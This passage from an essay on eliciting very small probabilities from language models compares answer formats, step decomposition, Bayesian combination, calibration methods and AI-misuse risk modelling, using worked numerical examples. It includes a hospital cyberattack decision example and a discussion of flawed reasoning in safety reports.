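Another method replaces the known risk with a lottery. The forecaster chooses between winning a prize if the event happens and having, say, a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning the same prize. The interviewer changes the odds until the two options seem equally good. The cancer specialists in *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* often found these lotteries hard to imagine, because the situations were rare or the bets unethical. The method was also far too slow for the thousands of probabilities the researchers needed. Speed matters less with a model, but it's unclear what a bet on human extinction would mean for a model or a person.

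Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Always Tell Me The Odds*, tried having a language model make comparisons to produce probabilities for training data. They chose a different method that used computing power more efficiently, in which several models estimated each probability and another model graded their reasoning when the estimates differed a lot. Because they chose it for efficiency, their choice doesn't show which method is more accurate for rare events.

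A compromise is to ask for the order of magnitude first and the number second. A commenter in the forum discussion *Identify and validate better methods of eliciting low-probability forecasts* suggests asking whether a risk is between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100, between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and so on, then narrowing it down. This makes the forecaster think about the order of magnitude, which matters most. But the ranges form an answer scale, and the clinicians in Slovic and Monahan's study changed their estimates when the scale changed. A list of ranges that ends at 1 in 10,000 could produce very different answers from one that ends at 1 in 10 billion.

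The same commenter proposes reading answers back to people in another form. Someone who puts the extinction risk from biology at 1% and the risk from natural pandemics at 0.8% would hear that natural pandemics make up 80% of the biological risk, and could revise either number. This can catch a bad ratio between two risks, but not an error that makes both 1,000 times too high.

### Splitting an event into steps

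A rare event often requires several less unusual things to happen in turn. A forecaster can estimate each step, assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. In this invented example, every step is 1.5 times too high in the last column:

| Step, given the ones before it | True probability | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory worker catches a dangerous virus this year | 5% | 7.5% |
| The worker infects others before anyone notices | 20% | 30% |
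| Health officials fail to contain the outbreak | 10% | 15% |
| The outbreak kills at least a million people | 10% | 15% |
| All four | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,975 |

If four steps are each too high by a factor of 1.5, no single error looks serious, but the result is too high by a factor of 1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1. If each step were too high by a factor of two, the result would be too high by a factor of 16. Errors in different directions partly cancel, so if each step is typically off by a factor of two, independently and in either direction, the product is typically off by a factor of about four.

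Splitting an estimate into steps can still be worthwhile. If a direct estimate would be 100 times too high, multiplying four step estimates gives a better answer as long as each is less than 3.2 times too high. The steps also have ordinary probabilities, which models have been trained on and researchers can check. Even a model that never gives an estimate below 5% can reach 1 in 160,000 by multiplying four of them.

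The number of steps can affect the estimate as much as the evidence does. If a model tends to answer about 30% whenever it is unsure, multiplying four steps gives 0.8% and multiplying eight gives about 0.007%. Steps that are almost certain once the earlier ones have happened should get probabilities near 100%, and a model that rarely gives such high probabilities will make every long chain look improbable.

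Forgetting that the steps are conditional also makes the answer too low. Health officials might fail to contain 2% of all outbreaks but 10% of those that began unnoticed. Using 2% instead of 10% in the example would turn 1 in 10,000 into 1 in 50,000.

The table also describes only one laboratory, and if 20 similar laboratories carry the same risk, the combined risk is about 1 in 500. People can badly misjudge this total. In the "Unlikelihood Effect", they judge an outcome *less* likely after learning the small probability of every path that leads to it. *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* (Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves, 2024) reanalysed the original experiments and found that much of the effect came from a small group of people who gave extremely low answers. Software can add the probabilities, but somebody still has to identify all the paths.

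Dividing the period into years is safer in one respect, because the total risk is roughly the sum of the small yearly risks, so errors in the yearly estimates don't multiply together. At 1 in 10,000 a year, the risk over 74 years is 0.74%. If every yearly estimate is double what it should be, the total is also about double.

### Letting a formula combine the evidence

Forecasting systems usually give a model all the evidence at once and ask for a probability. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEAP*, a paper from September 2026, describe a system in which the model never states the final number:

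1. The system sets a prior, the probability before it looks at the evidence. The prior comes from historical data if there are any, and otherwise usually from a model that sees only the question.
2. In separate calls, the model reads one piece of evidence at a time and chooses labels for how strongly it supports each possible answer.
3. The system groups evidence that comes from the same source and keeps one item from each group.
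4. A fixed formula converts the labels into numbers and combines them with the prior.

For a yes/no question, the basic formula is Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

final odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio 1 × likelihood ratio 2 × …

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Suppose the prior is 1 in 10,000 and three pieces of evidence have ratios of 10, 3 and 0.5. Together they raise the odds 15-fold, which gives a probability of about 1 in 670. If the ratio of 10 comes from a report that appears in two news stories, and the system counts each story as separate evidence, the probability becomes about 1 in 68.

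Chen and colleagues compared this method with a single prompt containing the same evidence. Accuracy improved for all five models in the main test, but the Brier score improved for only three. In a more detailed test, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.184 to 0.088. Averaging two ordinary forecasts that used the same prior took about as much text and still left a gap of 0.147, so extra computation doesn't explain the improvement.

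The prior mattered most. Without it, the gap was 0.213, worse than for the single prompt. This is a problem for risks with no past frequency, because when LEAP has no reliable base rate for a question with fixed answers, it uses what its developers call an unbiased and conservative prior. If that means 50% for a yes/no question, the evidence has to favour "no" by about 10,000 to 1 before the answer falls to 1 in 10,000. The developers also found that LEAP's forecasts become more cautious when evidence is weak. This caution usually improves calibration on ordinary questions, but it can make the estimate for a very rare event thousands of times too high.

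There is some evidence that models update badly when they do it themselves. In March 2026, Farmer, Kochar and Lee (2026), in *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models*, had models give probabilities for the possible answers to 4,975 reasoning problems, before and after seeing evidence. They fitted this equation to the results:

log(new probability) = α × [log(old probability) + log(weight of the evidence)] + c

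The constant c keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Under Bayes' rule, the slope α is exactly 1. The models' average slope was 1.163, so on average they updated too far. When Bayes' rule would make one answer 4 times as likely as another, a model with this slope makes it 5 times as likely. The same slope turns 1,000 to 1 into about 3,100 to 1, and a million to 1 into 9.5 million to 1. If this slope held for rare events, estimates would be too low, and the error would grow as the events became rarer.

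This result may not apply to forecasts of rare events, because the problems were mostly exam-style questions. The slope also varied from 1.03 with a basic prompt to 1.26 when the researchers scaled the evidence up aggressively. They constructed the evidence weights themselves, so a slope above 1 may partly mean that their weights were too small. LEAP does not rely on the model's arithmetic, but its developers also had to decide how much each label should count. Halving or doubling the strength of all the labels made little difference in their tests.

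### Changing the wording of the prompt

A sentence or two of advice would be the cheapest improvement of all. Schoenegger and colleagues measured how much such advice changed the Brier score, compared with a plain request for a percentage. The models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227, and a negative change is an improvement:

| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur | −0.014 |
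| Start from how often similar events have happened | −0.011 |
| Don't let initial values or assumptions influence you | +0.001 |
| Split the event into parts | +0.007 |
| Don't favour round numbers unnecessarily | +0.011 |
| Give odds, then revise them under several conditions | +0.023 |
| Start with a prior and update it with Bayes' rule | +0.030 |
| Propose five answers and choose the best | +0.033 |

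Only the last three effects were statistically reliable in the main analysis, and all three made forecasts worse. A simpler analysis also found reliable gains from the first two instructions. But in a second study, which included two early reasoning models, combining prompts did not produce larger gains. A prompt that told models both to start from past frequencies and to reason step by step had no measurable effect.

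The Bayesian prompt moved the average forecast from 13 to 20 percentage points away from 50%, as expected if updates overshoot. LEAP also uses Bayes' rule but improved most results, perhaps because it uses a formula to update. This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different models and questions.

One prompt asked models to state odds, think of related events, give new odds for each and convert everything to a percentage. Forecasts with this prompt averaged 50%, while the six models' averages across all prompts in that study ranged from 41.5% to 44.8%. The prompt changed too many things at once to tell whether asking for odds raised the average.

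These results are a poor guide to tiny probabilities. The Brier score hardly changes near zero, so a prompt could greatly change a model's smallest estimates without any visible effect in the table. The most successful instruction, which asks about "out of 100 similar cases", could even make tiny estimates worse, because the smallest whole number above zero would mean 1%.

The warning about "initial values or assumptions" might also make estimates worse, because an event's past frequency is an initial value too, and often the best evidence available. Forecasts made with that warning were slightly closer to 50% than those made with the plain prompt.

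### Correcting the number afterwards

If a model's errors follow a pattern, software can correct its answers without changing the question. Platt scaling is a standard way to do this. Applied to log odds, it is

corrected log odds = A × stated log odds + B

An A above 1 moves forecasts away from 50%, and an A below 1 moves them towards it. B shifts all forecasts up or down. Researchers choose the A and B that give the best log score on questions with known outcomes. For example, if the slope of 1.16 applied to a model's final log odds, an A of 0.86 would undo it.

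Near zero, the result depends enormously on A. With B = 0:

| Stated probability | Corrected with A = 0.7 | Corrected with A = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 127 | 1 in 7,900 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 63 million |

The two corrections differ by a factor of two at 20% and about 4,000 at one in a million, so a value of A that fits ordinary questions well enough can be useless for questions about rare events.

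*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a more flexible correction, the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator. A small language model reads the question and another model's forecast, then produces a curve showing how plausible each probability from 0 to 1 is. The curve combines five beta distributions, a standard family of curves for describing uncertainty about a probability. Its average is the corrected forecast, and its width shows how uncertain that forecast is. The researchers trained the calibrator on the outcomes of 7,824 questions and on the spread of human forecasts or market prices for each question.

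For comparison, Dai and colleagues also used Platt scaling, but on the probabilities themselves instead of the log odds. That version is unsuitable for rare events, because 0.001 and 0.000001 are almost the same number on that scale and get almost the same correction. The average gaps between forecasts and outcomes were:

| Model and questions | Uncorrected | Platt scaling | Beta-Bernoulli calibrator |
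|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.104 | 0.034 | 0.027 |
| Qwen3-32B, Metaculus and Polymarket | 0.111 | 0.079 | 0.046 |
| Qwen3-32B, Kalshi | 0.097 | 0.148 | 0.059 |

Both corrections were fitted only to data from Metaculus and Polymarket. On Kalshi, a prediction market not included in that data, Platt scaling made calibration worse. Moving from questions about elections and interest rates to questions about human extinction is a much bigger change than moving from one prediction site to another.

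Neither method can learn a correction from events that have never happened. If every outcome is "no", each forecast p adds −ln(1 − p) to the log score, so lowering p always improves the score. Fitting Platt scaling to such data pushes B towards minus infinity, and every corrected probability goes to zero, whatever the model's original estimate. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator scores outcomes the same way but also learns from human forecasts. For extinction, it would therefore learn to imitate people, whose answers may be wrong by several orders of magnitude. The Metaculus forecasts also came in 100 bins, with 0.9% and one in a million in the same bin.

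Researchers could instead fit A and B using risks with known frequencies, such as causes of death and lottery wins, by comparing the model's stated log odds with the true ones. This would improve estimates of obscure but measurable risks. For extinction, it would help only if the model made the same kind of error as it does for lotteries.

### Combining answers from different formats

Averaging usually improves forecasts, so it is tempting to ask in several formats and combine the answers. The extinction survey's two medians for AI, 2% and 1 in 30 million, show why this doesn't settle much:

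| What to average | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| The probabilities (arithmetic mean) | 1% |
| The logarithms of the probabilities (geometric mean) | About 1 in 39,000 |
| The X values in "1 in X" | About 1 in 15 million |

The first and last results differ by a factor of 150,000, although the inputs are the same. The smaller answer barely affects the arithmetic mean. If that answer were 1 in a trillion instead of 1 in 30 million, the arithmetic mean would still be 1%, while the geometric mean would fall to about 1 in 7 million.

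Either of the first two rules can be justified. If someone thinks each answer has a 50% chance of being the true probability, the event's overall probability is the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean makes more sense if both answers are noisy readings of one underlying estimate and are equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low. But if the format pushes answers up or down, the errors aren't random, and averaging won't remove them. This also applies to prompts that ask for five estimates at once, if all five are in the same format.

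Taking the median across many formats doesn't solve the problem, because the median can depend on which formats are chosen. Suppose a model gives a probability of 2% when asked for a percentage, a decimal or odds, but 1 in 30 million when asked for "1 in X" or a logarithm. The median of all five answers is 2%. Without the decimal and the odds, the median is 1 in 30 million.

A better way to choose between formats is to test them on known risks. If a model's percent answers are typically 1,000 times too high for measured risks of about one in a million, and its "1 in X" answers are within a factor of three, it makes more sense to use only the "1 in X" answers than to give the two equal weight, at least for risks similar to those tested.

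## What a format difference means for using a model's risk estimates

If a model puts a risk at 1% in one format and 1 in a million in another, the choice of format can decide what someone does about it. Suppose a hospital would lose $200 million in a certain kind of cyberattack, and a backup system that costs $100,000 a year would prevent the whole loss. The two estimates then lead to opposite decisions:

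| Yearly probability of the attack | Expected yearly loss | Cost of the backup system | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 million | $100,000 | Buy it |
| 1 in a million | $200 | $100,000 | Don't buy it |

The break-even probability is the cost divided by the loss, here 1 in 2,000. If the system cost $100, both estimates would favour buying it, and if it cost $5 million, neither would. The format matters only for prices between $200 and $2 million, but that covers most things a hospital might realistically buy. (A hospital that a $200 million loss would bankrupt may reasonably pay more than the expected loss.)

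### Where models already supply the numbers

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published a method that uses language models in this way. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, divide the work into six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, such as a criminal group attacking small businesses with ransomware.
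2. Break each scenario into quantities and attack steps that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI, mostly from historical data, and have a specialist review it.
4. Choose benchmarks that measure relevant AI abilities.
5. Estimate how each quantity and step would change if attackers had an AI that could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates.

For cyberattacks, the combined figure is

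expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

An attack has to succeed at every step, so its probability of success is itself a product of the probabilities for each step. A computer draws a value for each factor from the range an estimator considers plausible, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to get a distribution of possible damage.

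*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. Nine human experts did the fifth step for only one of them, ransomware against small businesses. That scenario alone required 50 estimates from each expert, so Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulating five security specialists, made the estimates for the other eight. One human expert checked the model's estimates for implausible values.

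The model and human experts both estimated the ransomware scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These errors multiply, so if the number of attackers, the attempts and the damage were all 70% too low, the total would be 37 times too low even if the probability of success were exactly right. In the study, the human estimates implied a much larger increase in total risk from AI than the model's did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

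The format could also cause problems if this method were used for rarer events. The published prompt tells the model to avoid using only round increments, but then asks for "Final probability: 0.XX". If the model follows that template literally, its smallest answer above zero is 1%. This hardly matters for ransomware, where the steps in a sample scenario had probabilities such as 50%, 70% and 90%. But in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median human expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI gained certain abilities. With two decimals, that fivefold increase would become a change from 0.00 to 0.01 or 0.02.

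Engineering standards can be stricter still. US aviation rules, which the SaferAI researchers cite as an example of a risk threshold, require that failures preventing safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, had panels of models imitate the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates, read a summary of each other's reasons and revise. They tested the models' accuracy on predictions of how often AI agents succeed at cybersecurity tasks. The two leading models they tested were off by about 5 percentage points on average. That is good for success rates, but far too coarse to check an estimate of 1 in 10,000.

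Lorenz and Fritz also cite Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who used AI to help identify risks in nuclear reactors. Engineers can identify a possible failure without knowing its probability, but they usually need a probability to decide whether the failure is worth preventing.

### There may be no number behind the answer

Slovic and Monahan concluded that probability "was not represented consistently and quantitatively" in their participants' minds. Their best evidence is the probability of violence at which participants started calling a patient dangerous. Among young adults whose answers showed a clear threshold, it was typically 60% on the coarse scale and 20% on the fine one. Both thresholds were about 60% of the way along the printed scale, as if participants were choosing a position rather than a percentage.

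If a model works like this, it has no underlying probability that one format could express more accurately than another. Averaging the two answers would only produce a third arbitrary number.

Some experiments on models support this view. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), researchers told models to act only above a certain probability, worded the rule in several equivalent ways, and used the models' choices to estimate the probability at which they started to act. For weaker models, that probability changed with the wording. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) describes a related problem in medical diagnosis, where models' decisions reflected information about patients that was missing from their stated probabilities.

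But in the first of these experiments, even the weaker models' choices varied systematically, as if a single degree of belief lay behind all the wordings. The researchers conclude that models have such beliefs but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities. Similarly, a person lifting two boxes can be sure which is heavier without being able to give either weight in kilograms.

### A model may rank risks well and still misjudge their size

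If models can reliably judge which risks are more likely than others, people could use them to rank risks without trusting the numbers. In Slovic and Monahan's experiments, the order of the patients hardly changed between scales, and Lorenz and Fritz found something similar in models. They repeated a study in which security experts estimated how likely criminals were to develop malware with help from AIs at five ability levels. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates differed from one human panel's by an average of 12.8 percentage points and were mostly higher, but they put the five levels in the same order. The two human panels in the original study differed from each other by 16.6 points.

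The SaferAI researchers advise against basing decisions directly on their figures without further validation, but think the figures can help set priorities. For example, a security team that can fix only three of ten weaknesses needs to know only which three are most likely to be exploited, if all ten would cost the same to fix and do the same harm when exploited.

Most real choices need more than a ranking of risks by likelihood, though. Suppose one accident would kill 1,000 people and another would kill a million. The smaller accident causes more expected deaths only if it is more than 1,000 times as likely as the larger one, and a ranking doesn't show how many times as likely it is.

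The model can also rank risks in the wrong order. In the ransomware scenario, it sometimes predicted a smaller increase in risk from an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though the prompt said this AI could solve all the easier ones too. Murray and colleagues suggest that each task's relevance to the attack may have affected the estimates, or that their own ranking of the tasks by difficulty was wrong. Separately, a format that gives probabilities from 0 to 1 with only two decimals would round every risk below 0.5% to 0.00, so those risks could not be ranked against each other.

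### A consistent difference could be corrected

A model's risk estimates might still be useful if they differ between formats in a consistent way, because users who know about the difference could correct for it. A simple conversion between Slovic and Monahan's two scales would have worked well, and researchers could look for one between a model's formats.

This works only if the gap is about the same for every risk. Suppose a model gives these answers (invented numbers):

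| | Percent | "1 in X" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 1% | 1 in 300 | 3 |
| Risk B | 2% | 1 in 5 million | 100,000 |

No single correction can reconcile these answers. The two formats also rank the risks in opposite orders, so the model's ranking would be no more trustworthy than its numbers. If the percent answer were 100 times the other format's answer for both risks, the order would be the same in both formats and one correction would work for both risks. Measuring how much the gap varies between questions is therefore a good way to check whether a model's rankings and corrected estimates can be trusted.

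An estimate that looks like poor judgement can come largely from a different reading of the question, which can be corrected once someone notices it. When Lorenz and Fritz's models estimated how much ransom victims would pay, their answers were far below those of human experts. The background material said that 30% of victims pay, and that the ransom paid is $550,000 when they do. Most of the simulated experts had started from the product, $165,000, which is the average over all successful attacks, including those where nobody pays. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified that they meant the amount when a victim does pay, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median at every ability level. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates also started close to the human median, but rose to 1.7 times the median at the highest level.

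Other differences are harder to remove. Slovic and colleagues found that training the clinicians to judge probabilities did not eliminate the effect of the scale. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Jev, a model designed to give probabilities for decisions, and found that its answers to equivalent yes/no and multiple-choice questions differed by nine percentage points, which is larger than any rare-event probability. The researchers advise against mixing the two kinds of answer in one decision rule, and Jev's developer warns users not to apply a threshold tuned for one format to another.

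A correction may also stop working when the model changes. In Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware test, the first-round estimates of two simulated experts running on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, while those of the same simulated expert running on two models differed by 4.8. After the experts had seen a summary of each other's arguments, the gap between experts shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4.

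Correcting a model's estimates is worth trying for risks whose frequency people can count, but not for human extinction. If a model's answers about extinction differ widely between formats, it is safer to assume that none of them is a usable estimate of the risk's size, even if the model ranks the possible causes sensibly by likelihood.

### The chance that the reasoning is wrong

Even if all formats agree on a tiny probability, the reasoning behind it may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is really the risk *if the argument for it is sound*. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound. The overall probability is

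P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a model says that a catastrophe has a one in a billion chance. The user thinks there is a 1% chance that the model's reasoning is faulty and would put the risk at 1 in 10,000 in that case. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.99 + 0.0001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000001

The total risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the stated risk, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Ord and colleagues reach the same total with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and a 1 in 1,000 risk if there is a flaw. In a world of 8 billion people, the higher risk would raise expected extinction deaths from 8 to about 8,000.

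With the same 1% and 1 in 10,000, the effect on other stated probabilities is:

| Stated probability | Probability after allowing for faulty reasoning |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a trillion | About 1 in a million |

When a model's risk estimate is below one in a million, its exact value hardly matters, because the reasoning behind it could be wrong. The overall risk is at least the chance that the reasoning is faulty times the risk if it is.

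A 1% chance of faulty reasoning is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if they all received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, and a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in roughly 11% of statistical results.

Safety reports can have such flaws too. One analysis put the chance that a particle collider in New York State would destroy the Earth at less than 2 in a billion per year. It relied on about 30 steps, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would mean a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the analysis. It had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, but nobody would have been alive to observe the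 alternative. Their corrected estimate was even lower, so the mistake was harmless, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

Doubt about an argument can lower a stated risk of 10% as easily as raise it, as the table shows. But when an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, almost any other estimate would be higher. Ord and colleagues also apply this reasoning to their own method. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the stated one in a billion is right, the combined estimate is about 1 in 10 million, 100 times the stated risk.

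The risk if the reasoning fails is very hard to estimate, as Ord and colleagues admit, and it varies a lot between questions. If a model makes a mistake about a lottery, the chance of winning is still tiny, because millions of people buy tickets and few win. The floor on the overall estimate is therefore very low for lotteries, but it could be much higher for a new technology.

A separate argument can lower the floor, but agreement between formats doesn't, because the same mistake can lie behind every answer. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the total in the example falls to about 1 in 90 million. Physicists used this approach when they examined whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes. One argument was that such black holes would decay almost at once. Another was that, if they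 didn't, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Answers from two language models are much less independent, because the models learned from much of the same text and may share a mistake.

### What a careful user can do

The hospital in the earlier example should ask for the probability in at least two formats, in separate conversations, and record both answers. If the answers are 1% and 1 in 1,000, both are above the break-even point of 1 in 2,000, so the tenfold disagreement doesn't affect the decision and the hospital should buy the backup system. If they are 0.2% and 1 in 20,000, they fall on opposite sides of the break-even point, and the hospital shouldn't choose the one it prefers or hide the disagreement by reporting an average.

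The true probability may lie outside the range between the two answers. Lorenz and Fritz's simulated experts gave ranges with their estimates, and these ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. If the lower answer is extremely small, the user should also calculate the floor from Ord and colleagues' formula.

When the answers fall on both sides of the break-even point, the best next step is usually to look for a base rate, meaning how often similar events have happened. If 6,000 comparable hospitals suffered 60 such attacks in ten years (invented figures), the yearly rate per hospital is 60 in 60,000, or 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is then $200,000, twice the price of the system.

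The hospital should also say where the base rate comes from, so that others can check it. The SaferAI researchers tested their review process by secretly changing three of twelve probabilities in a scenario, including one from 90% to 25%, along with the reasons for them. The reviewer, who knew that some values might be false, objected to all three. A change from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million would probably be much harder to notice without the source to compare it with.

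When there is no base rate and the range still includes the break-even point, the model's estimate can't settle the decision. The hospital has to decide on other grounds, such as whether it could survive the loss or whether a cheaper precaution would prevent most of it.
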